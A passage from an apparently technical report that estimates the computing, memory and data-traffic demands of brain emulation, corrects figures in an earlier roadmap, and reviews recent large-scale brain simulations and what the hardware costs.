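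The electrophysiology figure, by contrast, seems to be about ten times too high. At this level the model divides each neuron into about 10,000 short segments, called compartments, and calculates the voltage and ion currents in each. Each compartment needs about 1,000 operations per millisecond of brain time, so 10¹⁵ compartments need 10²¹ FLOP/s. The table's 10²² would be right only if each compartment needed 1,000 operations every tenth of a millisecond. An appendix to the roadmap repeats the calculation with 1,200 operations and gets 1.2 × 10¹⁸, which would be right only if 1,200 operations covered a whole second. If they cover a millisecond, the result is 1.2 × 10²¹, in line with the corrected table.

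The same line of the appendix gives a memory requirement of 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. The exponent is almost certainly a misprint, because the line allows 14 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ compartments, which comes to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits. Readers can ignore the larger number, which Zanichelli and colleagues repeat as the top of the range for storage.

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted only order-of-magnitude estimates, and they estimated that a tenfold error would move their forecast dates by about five years. In their printed table, simulating electrophysiology takes 10,000 times as much computing as simulating spikes. Correcting the two arithmetic errors reduces that to about 100 times.

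The metabolome total of 10²⁵ FLOP/s does follow from its inputs, which are 10¹⁶ compartments, 100 chemicals in each, 1,000 operations per chemical per update and 10,000 updates a second. Those inputs look high, though. They assume that updating one chemical concentration takes as many operations as updating a whole electrical compartment, and that every concentration is updated as often as the voltage. Calcium next to an active synapse may need such frequent updates, but many other substances change much more slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom note that gene activity, at the next level down, takes minutes to hours. If ten updates a second were enough for the typical chemical, the computing would fall to 10²² FLOP/s, but the simulation would still need an exabyte of memory.

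Nobody seriously proposes emulating a brain molecule by molecule. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, and a few microseconds at best, while an ion channel can take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect the method to supply numbers for coarser models instead.

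### How many pieces make up a neuron?

Much of the difference in how much computing a copy needs comes from the number of compartments each neuron is divided into. Modellers usually make each compartment so short that the voltage hardly changes from one to the next, which in a heavily branched neuron can mean a hundredth of a millimetre or less. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments are often thought to be enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other. A neuron with ten thousand compartments needs two thousand times as much computing as one with five.

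This is the earlier dispute about dendrites in another form, but it matters more for a copy. A copy has to reproduce anything the dendrites do that affects when the neuron fires, while a functional estimate can leave it out if a method that needs less computing gets the same result.

Modellers also disagree about how much computing a single compartment needs. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich (2004) compared eleven neuron models, counting the operations each one needs per millisecond of brain time and listing the firing patterns it can reproduce. The simplest integrate-and-fire neuron took 5 operations, his own model 13 and the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron 1,200. Izhikevich's model reproduces about as many firing patterns as Hodgkin–Huxley with about a hundredth of the operations, which led Sandberg and Bostrom to hope that similar shortcuts might exist for other parts of the brain.

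Simpler neuron models may save less computing than they seem to. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long first worked out how short the time steps had to be for each model's solution to be accurate, then compared how much computing the models needed. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron still needed the least, but the Izhikevich model needed about as much as the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Zanichelli and colleagues accordingly estimate that the Izhikevich model needs 10 to 40 operations per millisecond in a coarse run and hundreds or thousands in an accurate one. An estimate of a model's computing needs is therefore of little use unless it specifies the accuracy required.

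In a simulation of a whole brain of point neurons, synapses take up most of the computing resources because there are at least a thousand of them for every neuron. Researchers have studied the computing needs of synapse models much less than those of neuron models.

### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues made new estimates for two kinds of emulation. Their "simplified lower-bound" scenario uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses in which each spike produces a current that rises and fades along a fixed curve. Their "illustrative moderately complex" scenario uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each. Its synapses have short-term plasticity, meaning that heavy use depletes each synapse's limited resources, which recover within seconds.

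They followed Skocik and Long in counting the operations that the equations for one neuron and one synapse require, then multiplying by the number of neurons and synapses in each animal. They assumed 16-bit arithmetic and time-based simulation, which typically updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds. On these estimates, modern graphics chips (GPUs) could simulate a roundworm or a fruit fly, and a mouse would probably take a fairly small cluster of them. A human brain would need a very large cluster, but no more powerful than Colossus, which xAI had recently built from 100,000 chips. In theory, Colossus could exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

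A rough calculation shows why the human estimate is about that size. If each synapse takes ten operations per update, as in the roadmap, and is updated 10,000 times a second, then 10¹⁴ synapses need 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 10¹⁵ synapses need 10²⁰. The neurons add only 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, assuming 10¹¹ neurons with five compartments each and 1,200 operations per compartment per millisecond.

These are theoretical loads. A real machine would probably need a good deal more, because processors rarely run near their peak speed and the estimates leave out the computing needed to fit a model to data before running it.

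Neither scenario includes long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that underlies learning, so an emulation built this way could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom compared a brain without synaptic change to "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia". Both scenarios also omit neuromodulation and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. If neurons turn out to need hundreds of compartments instead of five, the resources needed to simulate them rise in proportion.

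Some of the omitted processes would probably add little computing. Many learning rules act only when a neuron fires, and Carlsmith guesses that learning takes 1 to 100 operations per spike, which would come to at most 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain, a small amount next to 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰. Carlsmith also expects slow chemical signals to need little computing, although nobody has shown that simulating them coarsely is good enough for a copy. Of the omissions, the number of compartments seems most likely to raise the total by a large factor.

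At a 2023 workshop on emulation, Michael Andregg, whose background is in nanotechnology and optical computing, suggested that the requirement may be less daunting than people assume, especially if simulating the brain at the level of circuits is enough (Andregg, 2023, *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*). The 2007 workshop couldn't settle whether circuit-level simulation is enough.

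### Updating every synapse, or only the active ones

Most of the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s goes on synapses where nothing is happening. A time-based simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds makes 10,000 updates a second, so for 10¹⁴ synapses:

10¹⁴ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁸ synapse updates per second

An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average:

10¹⁴ × 1 = 10¹⁴ synapse updates per second

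The saving is the number of steps per second divided by the firing rate, so it shrinks as neurons fire more often.

| Average firing rate | Updates at every 0.1 ms step | Updates only on spikes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per second | 10¹⁸ | 10¹³ | 100,000-fold |
| 1 per second | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 10,000-fold |
| 10 per second | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 1,000-fold |
| 100 per second | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 100-fold |

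The method works because the current from a simple synapse fades along a known curve between spikes, so the program can calculate its value when the next spike arrives. It can do the same for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, whose voltage between inputs has an exact formula.

Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless concluded that time-based and event-driven simulations would run at about the same speed, which seems to contradict the table. They used a cost formula from a 2007 review by Brette and colleagues, in which a time-based program updates every neuron at each step but handles a synapse only when a spike passes through it. With 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike a second and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the counts are:

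- time-based: 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁵ neuron updates, plus 10¹⁵ spike deliveries
- event-driven: 10¹⁵ spike deliveries, each of which also triggers a neuron update and some work to keep the queue of events in order

A neuron with 10,000 inputs, each firing once a second, receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. An event-driven program therefore has to update the neuron as often as a time-stepping program does. The large saving comes from not updating idle synapses, which a time-stepping program can also do. For example, if all the synapses on a neuron share one response curve, the program can add their currents into a single running total.

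Zanichelli and colleagues base their total on updating every synapse at every step. They find that updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it cuts the total by "a few orders of magnitude". In practice, the saving can be smaller than the table indicates, for several reasons.

The voltage in a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron changes continuously and has no simple formula for skipping ahead, so in the more complex scenario the neurons stay time-based even when the synapses don't. The whole simulation therefore needs at least the 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that the neurons use. Removing nearly all of the synapses' computing would reduce the total more than 100-fold if they originally took 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but less than threefold if they took only 10¹⁸.

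An event-driven program also has to sort and deliver every spike, and in a large, densely connected network with a high overall firing rate, that work may cancel out the saving. Direct electrical links between cells, called gap junctions, are another problem because they pass current all the time, not just when a neuron spikes. GPUs work best when they do the same operation on long, orderly blocks of data, and Zanichelli and colleagues find that most GPU software for brain simulation still lacks event-driven features. Neuromorphic chips, whose designers copy the brain's use of spikes, handle events directly. But Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest such systems, has room for 128 billion synapses, about a thousandth of the number in a human brain.

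Even with these reservations, Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is about enough arithmetic for a copy of the brain's wiring made from the simplest spiking neurons. In a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ spike deliveries a second at ten operations each take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the neurons themselves add up to 4 × 10¹⁵. This is hardly more than Carlsmith's estimate for matching the brain's function. A copy starts to need much more arithmetic than a functional match when it has to include what happens inside the cells.

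### Why memory runs short first

Arithmetic is only part of the hardware requirement, and event-driven methods do little for the rest of it. A computer has to store something about every synapse, including the ones that are idle. A single 32-bit number (four bytes) for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes:

10¹⁴ × 4 bytes = 4 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 0.4 petabytes

That covers only the strength of each synapse. The computer also has to store where each synapse leads, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so the wiring list at least doubles the total unless the program can compress it. Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes per connection, half for the wiring and half for the synapse's state. With 10¹⁵ connections, that comes to the 8 petabytes in their table. Some large simulations save memory by regenerating random connections as needed. A copy of a real brain can't do this, because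 its connections have to match the original's.

Kurzweil estimated that a general model of the brain would need 10¹³ bits of memory, but storing one 32-bit number per synapse would take 320 times as much. His figure for uploading a particular person, 10¹⁸ bits (125 petabytes), is much more likely to be enough, since it is more than ten times what the roadmap's electrophysiology model needs.

Someone without enough processors can also run the emulation slowly. At a hundredth of real-time speed, it needs a hundredth of the FLOP/s but the same amount of memory, and it might still be scientifically useful.

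Computer makers have increased speed much faster than memory. Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 teraFLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 1.74 exaFLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, processing power grew about 42,400-fold between the two machines while memory grew 540-fold. El Capitan is fast enough for the roadmap's printed spiking-network figure but has less than the 8 petabytes of memory needed to hold the network. The mismatch is much worse for an event-driven copy. A machine with El Capitan's proportions that ran at only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have about 3 terabytes of memory, less than a hundredth of what the synaptic strengths alone require. Anyone buying hardware for a brain copy would have to choose it for its memory and leave many of its processors idle.

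Moving the data is harder still. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds at real-time speed, a computer that updates every synapse must read the full 0.4 petabytes 10,000 times a second, which is 4 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second, and then write the new values back. Processors run fastest when they use each number many times after fetching it, but here the processor performs only a handful of operations on each synapse's state per step and must then wait for the next synapse's data.

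Hardware trends have made this worse. Every two years, peak computing speed has grown about threefold, while the rate at which chips read their memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they exchange data with one another has grown 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Engineers call the growing gap the memory wall. Sandberg and Bostrom had seen a version of it in 2008. In their data, the amount of memory a dollar buys rose tenfold every 4.8 years, but the time to reach an item in memory took 18.9 years to fall tenfold. They expected an emulation might need many small processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few powerful ones.

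If a simulated brain is spread over thousands of chips, the chips must exchange messages. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses and the program scatters the receiving cells at random over 10,000 chips. Almost every target will be on a different chip, so each spike sets off nearly a thousand messages. Placing neighbouring neurons on the same chip greatly reduces this number, because much of the brain's wiring is local, but long-range connections still need messages between chips. A simulation that runs in real time in steps of 0.1 milliseconds also has only that long to do each step's arithmetic and deliver any messages that the next step depends on.

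Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Kunkel and colleagues that identified the capacity of the links between processors as a key bottleneck in simulating networks of spiking neurons. A 2020 analysis by Cremonesi and colleagues covered models ranging from neurons treated as single points to neurons divided into many compartments. In all of them, the main limits were how fast processors could read memory and how long messages took to arrive.

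A requirement in FLOP/s can therefore make a copy look closer than it is. Zanichelli and colleagues found that a human-scale run fits on a frontier cluster, but they assumed that the links between chips keep up, and they warn that this may not hold. Better software might recover some of the lost performance. AI companies have spent a decade learning to spread large models efficiently over many chips, while most computational neuroscientists still work with a single GPU or a small cluster.

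### Measuring the brain's internal traffic

If communication is the tighter limit, it makes sense to estimate the brain's communication directly. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) does this using traversed edges per second, or TEPS. Computer scientists introduced this measure because FLOP/s had become a poor guide to how supercomputers handle large, complex data sets. In the benchmark, a computer builds a large random network of points and links, then follows the links outwards from a starting point until it has reached every point it can. This involves very little arithmetic, so the score depends almost entirely on how quickly the machine can look up scattered items in memory and pass information between processors.

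In the brain, each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversal. AI Impacts takes 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second:

1.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 = 1.8 × 10¹³ TEPS at the low end

3.2 × 10¹⁴ × 2 = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS at the high end

The record holder in November 2014 was Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. That is at the bottom of the brain's range and about a thirtieth of the figure at the top.

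This method avoids having to decide how many operations a spike counts as, which is a major difficulty in estimating FLOP/s. But it uses the same synapse counts and firing rates, so an error in either would make both kinds of estimate wrong.

The comparison also depends on the benchmark's networks being enough like a brain. The largest had about 2 × 10¹² points, twenty times the number of neurons in a brain, but each point had an average of only 32 links. AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 connections, counting both incoming and outgoing ones. It expects this difference to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of links. The benchmark's random wiring should, if anything, be harder for a computer to handle than the brain's more local wiring.

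AI Impacts interprets the result as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain in enough detail to include its connections and spikes. The count of traversed edges leaves out all signalling inside neurons. A model with thousands of compartments per cell also has to pass voltages between neighbouring compartments at every step, whether or not any neuron fires.

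## What have the largest brain simulations achieved so far?

Researchers can already simulate every region of the human brain on an ordinary computer if they model each region as a single unit, without individual neurons. They have also run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but these networks need one of the largest computers in the world, and most of their wiring is random.

### Every region on a desktop computer

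Researchers build a region-level model from a map that divides the brain into regions. Human brain maps have from tens of regions to about a thousand, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). The maps come with tables of the connection strength and distance between each pair of regions. The strengths usually come from diffusion MRI, a scan that tracks the movement of water along bundles of nerve fibres.

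Each region then gets a few equations for its average activity. A simple version is:

change in activity = response to total input − decay

total input = the region's own activity + the sum of (connection strength × activity) over the other regions

Signals take time to travel, so the program uses each distant region's activity from a few milliseconds earlier. Further equations convert the activity into the signal that an MRI scanner or scalp electrodes would record, so researchers can compare it with recordings from a real person.

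All this takes very little computing. A model with 1,000 regions has at most a million connections. If each connection takes ten operations per update, and the program makes 10,000 updates per second of brain time, the total is:

10⁶ × 10 × 10⁴ = 10¹¹ FLOP/s

An ordinary desktop computer can do that, and 100 regions would need only 10⁹ FLOP/s. These figures cover only average activity and would probably be far too low for Kurzweil's functional equivalents of the regions.

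The Virtual Brain, the best-known software for these models, is in a large clinical trial on brain diseases, according to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022). For epilepsy, researchers fit a model to a patient's scans, make some regions more excitable than others, and look for the settings that produce seizures like the patient's. The result gives surgeons another clue to where the seizures start.

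A model like this represents the patient's own fibre bundles but doesn't contain the patient's memories. Neuroscientists generally think the brain stores memories largely by changing the strengths of particular synapses. The brain has 100 trillion synapses and the model has at most a million connections, so each connection represents at least 100 million synapses on average. Learning a new phone number changes some of those synapses but not the fibre bundles, so the model would be the same before and after.

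In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call such approaches "descriptive models rather than executable simulators". This seems a little unfair, since region-level models do run and make predictions. But they don't include spikes or synapses, so a researcher who wants to alter those needs a model with neurons.

### Networks the size of a human brain

The table lists the largest recent spiking simulations and, for comparison, a smaller one of the macaque monkey. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer.

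| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Computing time per second of brain activity | Source of wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain (Fudan University) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 seconds | One man's MRI scans, filled in at random |
| CerebroSim (Sun Yat-sen University) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not reported | MRI scans, filled in at random |
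| Random network on Leonardo (Jülich and Italian partners) | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 1,024 GPUs | varies with memory settings | Random |
| The same network projected for JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | not run | none | Random |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | up to 32 seconds | Allen Institute data on mice |
| Macaque visual areas (Jülich and Italian partners) | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | about 15 seconds | Macaque anatomy |

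Golosio and colleagues projected that JUPITER, a German supercomputer, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. That is nearly 90 times as many neurons and nearly 40 times as many synapses as in the largest network they actually ran, which had 230 million neurons. They ran it on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer whose operator limits larger runs. To estimate what bigger machines could hold, they had four GPUs each build its own share of a much larger network, without the rest of it, and measured the memory and time this took. This tests whether the network would fit, but does not simulate any neurons firing.

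The Digital Brain ran at full human size, at least by number of neurons. Its synapse count is harder to judge because estimates for the human brain differ. The stated 47.8 trillion is about half of the usual round number, but only about a twentieth of the thousand trillion reported in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier paper on the same project.

Even 47.8 trillion may be generous. Lu and colleagues give each neuron in the cortex an average of 1,000 inputs, but each neuron in the cerebellum only 100, and the cerebellum has 80% of the neurons. Allowing 1,000 inputs for the few remaining neurons, the total is:

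16.33 billion × 1,000 + 68.98 billion × 100 + 0.69 billion × 1,000 ≈ 23.9 trillion

Doubling this gives 47.8 trillion. The most likely explanation is that they count each connection twice because it acts through two types of receptor. If so, the model has about 24 trillion separate connections between neurons.

The Digital Brain runs more slowly when its neurons fire more often. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute at an average of 7 spikes per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30. Carlsmith puts real neurons at only 0.1 to 1 spike per second, but the simulation probably wouldn't run much faster at that rate, because cutting the rate from 15 to 7 reduced the computing time by less than a fifth.

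The timing runs were also short. Lu and colleagues simulated four seconds of activity and based their timings on the last 0.8 seconds. In a commentary on the work, *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024), Felix Wang and James Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories point out that many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months, so researchers would ideally like simulations that run much faster than real time. At the Digital Brain's best speed, simulating one month would take more than five years.

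### How much does detail cost?

The mouse cortex simulation has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the Digital Brain, but each one is far more detailed. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, helped lead the project and said that each neuron is modelled as a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments (GeekWire, 2025). Simulating one second of activity in the whole cortex took at most 32 seconds, whereas Arkhipov said that models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

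Comparison with the macaque model shows how much of the computing goes into simulating that detail. The macaque model covers 32 areas involved in vision, each represented by a patch of one square millimetre, and has almost as many synapses as the mouse cortex model, but each neuron is modelled as a single point. Golosio and colleagues ran it on 32 GPUs at about twice the speed, relative to real time, of the mouse cortex simulation, which used more than 145,000 nodes.

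The Fugaku run also gives a rough check on the estimates for a detailed human brain. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaFLOP/s for it (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second). If the computer kept this up for the full 32 seconds, then one second of brain activity took:

7.31 × 10¹⁵ × 32 = 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per neuron. At the same rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, close to the corrected figure of 10²¹ for the electrophysiology level in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The agreement is partly luck, because the roadmap assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron and the mouse model had only hundreds, so each of the model's compartments must have taken far more operations than the roadmap assumed. Most human neurons are also small cells in the cerebellum, which might need less computing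 than cortical cells.

Arkhipov thinks a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but it might not run at a useful speed. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of the macaque's brain activity would take about six hours.

### Why CerebroSim used about 1% of its computer's speed

CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues describe in a September 2026 preprint, has the most synapses of any network in the table that has actually run. It ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) reports that LineShine took first place in June with 2.198 exaFLOP/s, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Feng and colleagues give each node a peak speed of 120.6 teraFLOP/s, so the nodes they used had a combined peak of:

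18,432 × 120.6 × 10¹² = 2.22 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

The simulation sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, which is 1.1% of that. The mouse cortex simulation ran at about 2% of the benchmark speed of the nodes it used.

The main reason is the time it takes to read memory. To deliver a spike, the program has to look up many scattered records and make a small change to each. A LineShine node can read about eight terabytes per second from its fastest memory, which is a trillion eight-byte numbers. To reach its peak speed, it would have to perform about 120 operations on each number. Delivering a spike might take one or two per number, in which case even a perfect program would reach only one or two per cent of peak speed during this stage.

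The nodes also have to exchange data about each spike. The average message is only 357 bytes, while the links between nodes work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues avoid much of this inefficiency by using the brain's signal delays. A spike that takes several milliseconds to travel along a real nerve fibre doesn't have to reach its target in the simulation any sooner, so the program can bundle it with other spikes and send them while the processors do other work. This improved the program's overall performance by 59% to 262% compared with a standard method in which every process receives a large volume of spikes it doesn't need.

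A supercomputer's headline speed is therefore a poor guide to how well it will simulate a brain, and the low percentage doesn't mean that the programmers did a poor job. The Digital Brain's GPUs, for example, had a combined peak of 151 petaFLOP/s, about 15 times Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. The simulation still ran at least 65 times slower than real time, even though it used the simplest kind of spiking neuron.

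CerebroSim's speed relative to real time is unknown. Feng and colleagues report that the main stage took about 2,900 seconds, but not how many seconds of brain activity it simulated.

Neuromorphic machines ought to suit this work better, partly because they keep memory close to the processors, but so far they are too small. China's Darwin Monkey, which is on a similar scale to Hala Point, has more than two billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, according to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*. By Arkhipov's count, a macaque has three times as many neurons, although the article puts the two roughly on a par. Darwin Monkey also has only about 50 synapses per neuron, compared with thousands in a real brain. Lu and colleagues think that SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic system used in Europe's Human Brain Project, and its successor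 SpiNNaker2 may have the potential for large-scale simulations. They see the amount of hardware and the irregular long-range connections as obstacles to simulating a human brain.

### Where the wiring comes from

None of the human-sized networks uses a real person's wiring, because nobody has mapped it. For the Digital Brain, Lu and colleagues scanned the paper's corresponding author and divided his brain into 23,863 voxels, cubes three millimetres on each side. They set the number of neurons in each voxel according to its volume of grey matter, and used diffusion MRI to estimate how likely the neurons in one voxel are to connect to those in another. The program then generated individual connections at random from these probabilities. For the layers within the cortex, they used a wiring plan from the visual cortex of cats.

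An average voxel in this model contains 3.6 million neurons, so the scan constrains how many connections run between large groups of cells, but not which cell connects to which. If the researchers ran the program again with different random numbers, they would get a different network that fits the scan of that man's brain equally well. Diffusion MRI also can't show which way a fibre carries signals, so the direction of the long-range connections is partly guesswork.

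CerebroSim uses much the same approach, with random strengths and delays for its synapses. It can regenerate these random connections instead of storing them, which cut memory use to 21.8% of the original in small tests. This method would not help to run a copy of a real brain.

Both networks use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which all follow the same simple equations but with different settings. The synapses are static, so the networks can't learn or form memories. Feng and colleagues left out lasting changes in synapses because they thought there was too little biological evidence to model them reliably across a whole brain. The Digital Brain also leaves out signal delays between neurons, which region-level models often include.

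The mouse cortex model is based on better data. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model with 86 regions that the team built from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. The connection data show which regions send fibres to which, but not individual synapses, whereas models of the fruit-fly brain can start from a map of the actual wiring. The mouse model also lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Arkhipov told GeekWire that improving on these would take much more data than anyone has now.

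### How closely do the models match real brains?

To check that their program worked as intended, Lu and colleagues placed a small test network inside the large one, ran the same small network separately on an ordinary processor, and got identical spike times over one second. The size of the time steps affects accuracy more. Steps of one millisecond produced errors of about 5% in the neurons' voltages within a second, compared with steps a thousand times shorter, and the errors tend to grow in longer runs.

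Checking whether the model behaves like a brain is much harder. Lu and colleagues rely on functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. With the man at rest, the correlation between the model's signals and his averaged 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, their method keeps adjusting the model's synapse strengths to make its output follow the measured signal, so a high correlation mostly shows that the adjustment worked.

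The researchers also tried a more demanding test, in which the man rated how pleasant pictures were from 0 to 10. They adjusted the input to the model's main visual area until the activity there matched his scans, then let the activity spread through the rest of the model. The correlation between the model's activity and his real signals was above 0.98 in the fitted area, but averaged 0.53 across the brain and only 0.35 in the brainstem.

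Lu and colleagues then used a statistical model, trained on his real brain activity, to predict his ratings from the simulated activity. Over 30 trials, the predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.575, which is better than chance but accounts for only about a third of the variation. The simulation had also started from his own visual signals, which may already have contained some information about his ratings. Giving a region-level model the same input would test whether simulating 86 billion neurons improves the predictions.

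CerebroSim has even less evidence behind it. Feng and colleagues plot the firing of 5,638 neurons, about one in every 15 million, under "epilepsy" and "normal" settings. They describe the epileptic activity as more irregular and less stable, but they don't compare it with recordings from a patient. They also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and functional MRI signals. They call this a promising direction for research, but it is also a reason to doubt the models, because functional MRI is one of the few ways to watch a whole human brain at work.

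The people who build these simulations often acknowledge their limits. Arkhipov said that being able to run a simulation doesn't make it complete or accurate. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side of the mouse project, called it "only the first step". Thomas Nowotny, who develops software for simulating spiking networks, distinguishes brain-sized simulations from simulations of the brain, and by that standard the Digital Brain and CerebroSim are only brain-sized.

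### Is size worth having on its own?

Simulating a network at full size can be scientifically useful even when the details are crude. A neuron in the cortex receives thousands of weak inputs. A modeller who shrinks the network usually has to give each neuron fewer, stronger inputs to keep it firing at the same rate. That can change how correlated the neurons' activity is, so the smaller network may behave differently just because it was shrunk. A full-size network with the full number of connections would avoid this problem.

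The Digital Brain avoids only part of it, since its cortical neurons have 1,000 inputs each and Lu and colleagues say real ones can have up to 10,000. They fitted the model using a network of 200 million neurons with about 100 connections each, and found that larger networks with the same settings produced "highly consistent" MRI signals. If a network with less than a four-hundredth of the neurons gives much the same signals, researchers can't use those signals to tell what the other neurons add. Size may still matter for the timing of individual spikes, but nobody can record enough spikes across a human brain to find out.

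Researchers would also like to use these models to study how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages a network, and eventually to try out treatments. They will need software that can handle billions of neurons, and it makes sense to solve the communication problems before the biological data arrive. The large runs have made progress on those problems. CerebroSim kept 94% of its efficiency when Feng and colleagues spread the whole-brain model over four times as many nodes.

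Wang and Aimone agree that scale is valuable but expect size and detail to conflict increasingly. They credit the Digital Brain as the first simulation of its size to combine measured biological constraints with a cognitive task, but note that such experiments can only "paint the brain in broad strokes". They estimate that it had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the speed of an exascale computer, one that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. They inferred that the largest computers were already nearly able to model every synapse. CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses support that inference if the usual round estimate of the number of synapses in the brain is right.

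The next improvements they discuss are synapses that release their chemicals unpredictably, connections that change with learning, and neurons with realistic dendrites. Each would require more computing even with the same number of neurons. Wang and Aimone think the neurons could eventually take more computing than the synapses, and the total could far exceed what today's supercomputers can provide.

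## Is that much computing cheap yet?

A computer that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which Kurzweil thought was enough to simulate all the regions of the brain, cost between $70,000 and $700,000 in 2026. He had expected it to cost $1,000 by around 2020. The range is wide because it depends on what the price includes and how precise the arithmetic has to be.

### What counts as cheap?

The usual measure is a chip's peak speed divided by its purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts this measure for graphics chips, leaving out the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings.

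The cost also depends on whether you count the whole computer or only the chip. Nvidia plans to charge $55,000 for each of its new Rubin data-centre chips, according to Morgan Stanley estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. But a complete rack of 72 chips costs about $7.8 million, or $108,000 per chip. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reports a higher estimate of $9.1 million per rack from the research firm Bernstein. Bernstein's analysts expect memory prices to keep rising until Rubin racks ship in large numbers in 2027.

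Electricity costs much less than equipment and buildings. Bernstein estimates that power for a data centre drawing one gigawatt would cost about $1.3 billion a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the equipment and buildings would lose $7.9 billion a year in value.

People also disagree about what price counts as cheap. Moravec used $1,000 because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. Grace (2015) found this hard to follow, since a $1,000 machine that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost only about 16 cents an hour. She preferred a threshold of $1 million, roughly the value of a computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years. At the recent rate of progress, the price of the same computing power falls from $1 million to $1,000 in about 17 years.

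The other complication is precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. Going from 32 bits to 64 cuts the speed by a factor of about 16 or more, because AI seldom needs 64-bit arithmetic and Nvidia has made it a low priority. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough for a synapse, while Zanichelli and colleagues assumed 16-bit arithmetic for an emulation. Kurzweil's "calculations per second" could refer to operations at any of these precisions.

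### Prices in 2026

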